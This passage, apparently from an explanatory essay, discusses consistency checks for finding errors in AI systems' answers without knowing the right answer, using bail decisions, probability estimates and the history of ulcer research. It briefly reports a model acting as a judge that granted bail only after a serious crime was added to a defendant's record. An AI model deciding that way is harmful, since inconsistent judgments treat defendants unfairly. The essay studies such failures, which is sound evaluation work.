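- **Bail.** A longer criminal record shouldn't improve a defendant's chance of release. A model acting as a judge sometimes granted bail only after the researchers had added a serious crime to the defendant's record.

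In each case at least one answer must be wrong (or unreasonable, for bail), and a person can see this without being a better chess player than the program. Sometimes the check also gives a minimum size for the error. If a system puts the chance that a treatment works at 70% and the chance that it doesn't at 50%, the two add up to 120% instead of 100%, so at least one must be off by 10 percentage points or more, whatever the right figures are.

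But passing these checks doesn't show that a system is right. Like the label-free methods that look for consistent answers, they can't distinguish a true theory from a consistent false one, such as the acid theory of ulcers. A system could also give the same wrong answer about ulcers however the researchers phrased the question.

Researchers can use the same checks on the experts. In 1926, comparing geologists' belief in sunken land bridges with the lightness of continental rock would have exposed a weakness in the case against continental drift, but it wouldn't have shown that the continents had moved.

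A check might also show that a system is repeating a consensus it doesn't otherwise rely on. Suppose a system trained on text from before 1975 named acid as the main cause of ulcers, but also predicted that patients who happened to take antibiotics for something else would relapse less often. These answers are hard to reconcile. The system might have taken the first from textbooks and inferred the second from scattered reports, or the second might be a mistake. It would take a trial of antibiotics to find out.
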